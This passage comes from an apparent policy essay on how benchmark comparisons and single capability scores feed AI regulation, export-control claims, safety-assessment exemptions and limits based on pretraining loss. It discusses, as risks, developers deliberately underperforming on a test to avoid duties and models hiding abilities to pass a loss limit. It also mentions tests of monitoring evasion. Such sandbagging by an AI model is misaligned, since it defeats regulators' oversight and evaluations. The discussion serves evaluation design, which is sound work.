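| Export controls | Each country's best models in each domain, with and without the controls |
| Legal duties for the most advanced models | General capability, against a reference model |
| Excusing a model from a full safety assessment | Danger, against a model that has had one |
| Relaxing safeguards after a rival's release | The help each model gives with a particular kind of harm |
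| Procurement | Success and cost on the buyer's own tasks |
| Pacing AI development | Capability after all training, and particular hazards |

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that match a rival on one benchmark and so look better overall than they are. The opposite error, in which similar overall scores hide a model's strength in one dangerous domain, matters just as much for safety. Suppose an index gives five domains equal weight, and a new model trails its rival by 8 points in four of them but leads by 30 in cyber security. Its total is 0.4 points lower than the rival's, so an official who saw only the totals would miss the new hazard. GLM-5.2 was a milder case, since CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cyber security than overall.

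### National leads and export controls

CAISI bases its estimate of the American lead on the most capable publicly released model from each country. This method can understate the capability available in a country whose models specialise in different domains. Suppose one country has three specialised models, each scoring 90 in a different domain and 60 in the other two, while another country has a single model that scores 75 in all three. The second country's model has the higher average, 75 to 70, but users in the first country can get 90 in any of the three domains by choosing the right model. A claim about a national lead in cyber security should therefore be based on each country's best cyber models, whatever their overall scores.

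Comparisons of public models also leave out systems that companies haven't released. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's most capable system in early December 2026 was one it used only internally.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Even a perfectly measured gap between American and Chinese models would not show whether such controls work. If Chinese models are eight months behind, they might have been two months behind without the controls, or eight months behind anyway. A tie would not prove that the controls had failed either, because Chinese labs might have been ahead without them. Officials need evidence about what limits those labs, such as how much computing power they can get.

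### The EU's test for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". One ground for this classification is having high-impact capabilities, defined as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so classification depends partly on parity with those models.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to July 2026, evaluators can use benchmarks to decide whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, even if it was trained with less computing power.

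A study for the Commission's research centre proposes a way to make the comparison. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, apply principal component analysis to the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks and use the first component as the measure of general capability. A model's combined score is

3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25,

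where G, P, M and H are its results on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH Level 5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. A model qualifies if it scores at least as high as a reference model that the regulator chooses. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which gives a threshold of 0.99. A model with 62% on all four tests would pass, with a score of 1.04. So would many models with uneven results, since 14 extra points on the mathematics test make up for 10 missing points on GPQA Diamond.

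Chance can decide which side of the threshold a borderline model falls on. A model that scores about 50% on the roughly 200 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 3.5 points, which moves the combined score by 0.12. That test alone makes the combined score uncertain by about 0.23 either way, so a regulator needs to decide in advance how to treat models that close to the threshold.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would stop testing a model that does poorly on an early benchmark, to save money. Their example floor for MMLU-Pro is 65%. A model with 64% on that test and 62% on the other three would drop out at the first step, although its combined score would be 1.10. A specialist with 60% on MMLU-Pro and 90% on the other three would also drop out, despite a combined score of 3.1. The floors are illustrative, but any floor can exclude a model because of one weakness.

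A floor also makes the extra duties easy to avoid, because a developer only has to underperform on one test. The study suggests that the regulator rerun tests and use its own result if it is substantially higher. It also predicts that developers will worry about their reputations, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. That deterrent weakens once customers start to ignore an old benchmark.

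The study recommends a varied set of tests and warns against relying on mathematics alone. It also notes that coding tests would be of little use in assessing biological capabilities. Its method is a proposal, and the Commission's publication of it is not an endorsement.

### Models similar to one already assessed

Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must have independent experts assess their riskiest models. A developer is exempt if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts or has already shown the model to be comparably safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Developers of such "similarly safe or safer" models may not have to publish safety summaries either, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

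A developer needs more than a benchmark tie to claim this exemption. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the models must also be similar in other ways, such as architecture, and developers typically have this information only about their own models. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the rules, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

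Restricting the exemption in this way makes sense because models from one family usually share training data and methods. A tie between them on a few tests is therefore better evidence that they are alike in other respects than a tie between models from rival labs would be.

The comparison should also be one-sided, because it doesn't matter for safety if the new model is much weaker than the assessed one. The developer needs to rule out that the new model is more dangerous in any relevant domain. An average score across domains cannot show this, because weakness in biology doesn't reduce cyber risk.

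Equally capable models are not necessarily equally safe. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions far more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested. Its refusals also varied within cybersecurity, where it refused most openly malicious requests but none of the tasks that involved building an exploit.

### When a rival releases a comparable model

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that specify dangerous capabilities in advance and link test results to release decisions, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes. The review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, and singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on benchmark scores.

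A company may want to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It could argue that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, so its own model adds little danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed this under conditions that included confirming that the risk had really changed.

Two models that tie on a test of a dangerous capability may still let an attacker do more together than either does alone. Suppose each completes half the tasks in a cyber test. If they complete the same half, an attacker who already has one gains nothing from the other. If their successes are independent, an attacker who can try both completes 75% of the tasks, and if they complete opposite halves, the attacker completes all of them. A company that claims its model adds no risk beyond an existing one therefore needs to compare the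 two models' results task by task.

Evaluators and governments also need to know what attackers can get from each model. The developer of a closed model can block some requests, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. If a rival's model is closed and well protected, equal capability is a poor reason to release another model with less protection.

A more direct test would measure how much each model helps people carry out an attack. The Frontier Model Forum describes simulations in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack, with and without an AI model. Evaluators could add a third group that uses the rival's model. If the new model helped novices no more than the rival's did, within a stated margin, the company would have better evidence than a benchmark tie. It would still need to check what attackers could do with both models.

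### Procurement

A government department that buys a model for translation has little use for the model's average score across five technical domains. It should test models on the kind of text it translates and compare their costs, which can differ greatly between equally capable models.

When CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of an American model, it first excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text for which developers charge). This left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much for new input but less than a fifth as much for input it had recently processed, so which model is cheaper depends on the task. If both models used the same number of tokens, reading a million new tokens once and writing a 10,000-token answer would cost $1.77 with DeepSeek and $0.80 with GPT-5.4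 mini. A long coding task with 10 million tokens of repeated input, 200,000 of new input and 100,000 of output would cost $0.84 with DeepSeek and $1.35 with GPT-5.4 mini.

CAISI's cost comparison covers only tasks that both models solved. A buyer also pays for failed attempts and for the staff who correct them, so the model that is cheaper on those tasks may cost more overall.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

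In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing developers by a quite different single number, pretraining loss (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. For each token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. These losses are averaged over many tokens, and a lower average means better prediction. Perplexity is e^loss, the same measure on another scale.

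Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

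The table uses figures that Faisal reports from Kaplan's post. The last column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

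Loss figures from different labs are not directly comparable either. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 175, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.69. The second figure falls in the range of 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities". A per-token limit would therefore restrict Anthropic sooner, so the company has an interest in opposing one.

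Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily create a shared set of texts for all the labs. Dividing each model's total loss on those texts by the number of characters, instead of tokens, would put the models on the same scale.

Cheating is harder to prevent. Developers normally want good scores, but under a limit they would benefit from bad ones. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but it would assign zero probability to any word with a Z, so its loss on a text containing one would be infinite. Auditors would notice that, but to catch subtler versions they might have to inspect the training data and try to bring out hidden abilities.

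Kaplan expects that a limit would also lead labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the company's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues also worry that labs would save up improved training methods and use them all at once if the limit ended. They still support the proposal as a first step, because a slower pace would allow more time and labs could add other limits later.

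Kaplan would use three measures in addition to loss: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Combining a general score with tests for particular dangers would avoid judging a dangerous model safe because its average score is low.

The third measure is difficult for outsiders to check at one lab, and comparing two labs on it would be harder still. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

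Amodei has suggested another rule that depends on comparisons. According to Faisal, labs would wait a set number of days before using an internal model for AI research if that model advances the frontier. A lab would have to decide whether its model advanced the frontier, and a tie with a rival on one test could wrongly suggest that it did not.

### The case for a single number

A law or an agreement between labs needs a clear threshold, and officials can apply a single number more consistently than a table of twenty results. A single number also shows change over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's time horizon showed a similar acceleration later that year. It would be hard to see this in a list of individual benchmarks, because most become too easy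 after a year or two.

Using a single combined score also makes it harder to choose favourable results. Suppose two models are equally good at everything, and an evaluator compares them on 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by accident. The chance of at least one such difference is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If everyone agrees beforehand to use one combined score, the chance is 5%. This protection disappears if a developer can choose among several indices after seeing the results.

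Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the index's tests and threshold every six months. This helps keep the index useful, but a score on the new tests may mean something different from the same score on the old ones. A regulator can reduce this problem by running some older models, including the reference model, on the new tests.

A single score is better suited to triggering an assessment than to exempting a model from one. A high score is a good reason to look for dangers, since capable models tend to be good at many things. A low score is weaker evidence of safety, because a model can be exceptionally good in one domain even when abilities across domains are strongly correlated. Regulators could use the score to select most of the models that need assessment and add short tests for particular hazards to find the others.

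### What makes a comparison fair

Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, notes that rules triggered by a model's capabilities depend on accurate evaluations, and it counts the test conditions and grading as part of an evaluation. Evaluators should therefore choose the tests, their weights and the equivalence margin (the largest difference they will ignore) before they see any results.

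Some tests should be kept hidden from developers. This is difficult if the law requires developers to assess their own models, because they need the questions to do so. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest public tests for these self-assessments, and possibly hidden tests as a check.

Models should also have the same tools and budget. CAISI limits agents by "weighted tokens", which count output in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 tokens of new text, but rereads its earlier work so often that its total input is 10 million tokens. It uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000 weighted tokens, slightly more than CAISI allows for a task on SWE-Bench Verified. A model that reasons at length reaches the limit sooner, so evaluators should check whether the gap between models changes with a larger budget.

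Two models may not both perform best under the same settings. CAISI allowed for this by using Z.ai's own prompt for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests. Evaluators can let every developer supply a prompt, then test each model with both a common setup and its developer's preferred one. If the models tie in only one of these setups, the evaluators should limit their conclusion to that setup.

How much effort evaluators need to put into elicitation depends on the decision. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept fairly basic tools for agents because they only need to compare models with one another. Underestimating both models equally doesn't help when the question is whether a model is dangerous. Signatories to the EU code must use methods at least as good as the state of the art and match what potential misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*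 (2025). That can include further training and better tools.

Evaluators should switch off the outer filters on all models when comparing what the models can do. If they want to compare the help that the public can get, they should test closed models with their filters on and open-weight models with the modifications users could make. Mixing the two kinds of result would make a capable model with a strong filter look weak.

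Finally, evaluators should publish each domain's score and error range beside the total, so that readers with different purposes can use the same comparison.

### From a claim to a conclusion

Suppose a developer announces that its new model B matches a rival's model A on a public coding test. B scored 74%, and A's developer had reported 75%. Before testing, an evaluator sets an equivalence margin of 5 points and chooses two more tests. She then runs both models on all three with the same tools and budgets and with the outer filters off.

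On the public test, which has 500 tasks, she gets the same scores as the developers. A alone solves 50 tasks and B alone solves 45. If b and c are the numbers that only one model solves and n is the number of tasks, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which is 1.9 points here. She calculates the other two in the same way.

| Test | Model A | Model B | B's lead, with interval |
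|---|---|---|---|
| Public coding test, 500 tasks | 75% | 74% | −1 point (90%: −4 to +2) |
| Held-out coding test, 300 tasks | 60% | 52% | −8 points (95%: −14 to −2) |
| Building exploits, 100 tasks | 20% | 35% | +15 points (95%: +5 to +25) |

The first interval lies inside the margin, so the evaluator can say the models are equal to within 5 points on the public test. She can't say that B matches A at coding, because B is behind on the new held-out tasks. B's developer may have prepared it for the public test, or those tasks may require something B does less well. A tie on both coding tests would have supported a claim about coding in general, but not about science or office work.

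A company that needs help with tasks like those in the public test can choose between the models based on price, but an official who wants to know whether B's developer has caught up with A's needs results from many more domains.

B's developer cannot use the coding tie to argue that its model adds no cyber risk, since B is clearly better at building exploits. Even if B had tied with A on exploits too, a government would still need to know whether 35% was already dangerous, because two equally capable models can both be capable enough to need safeguards.
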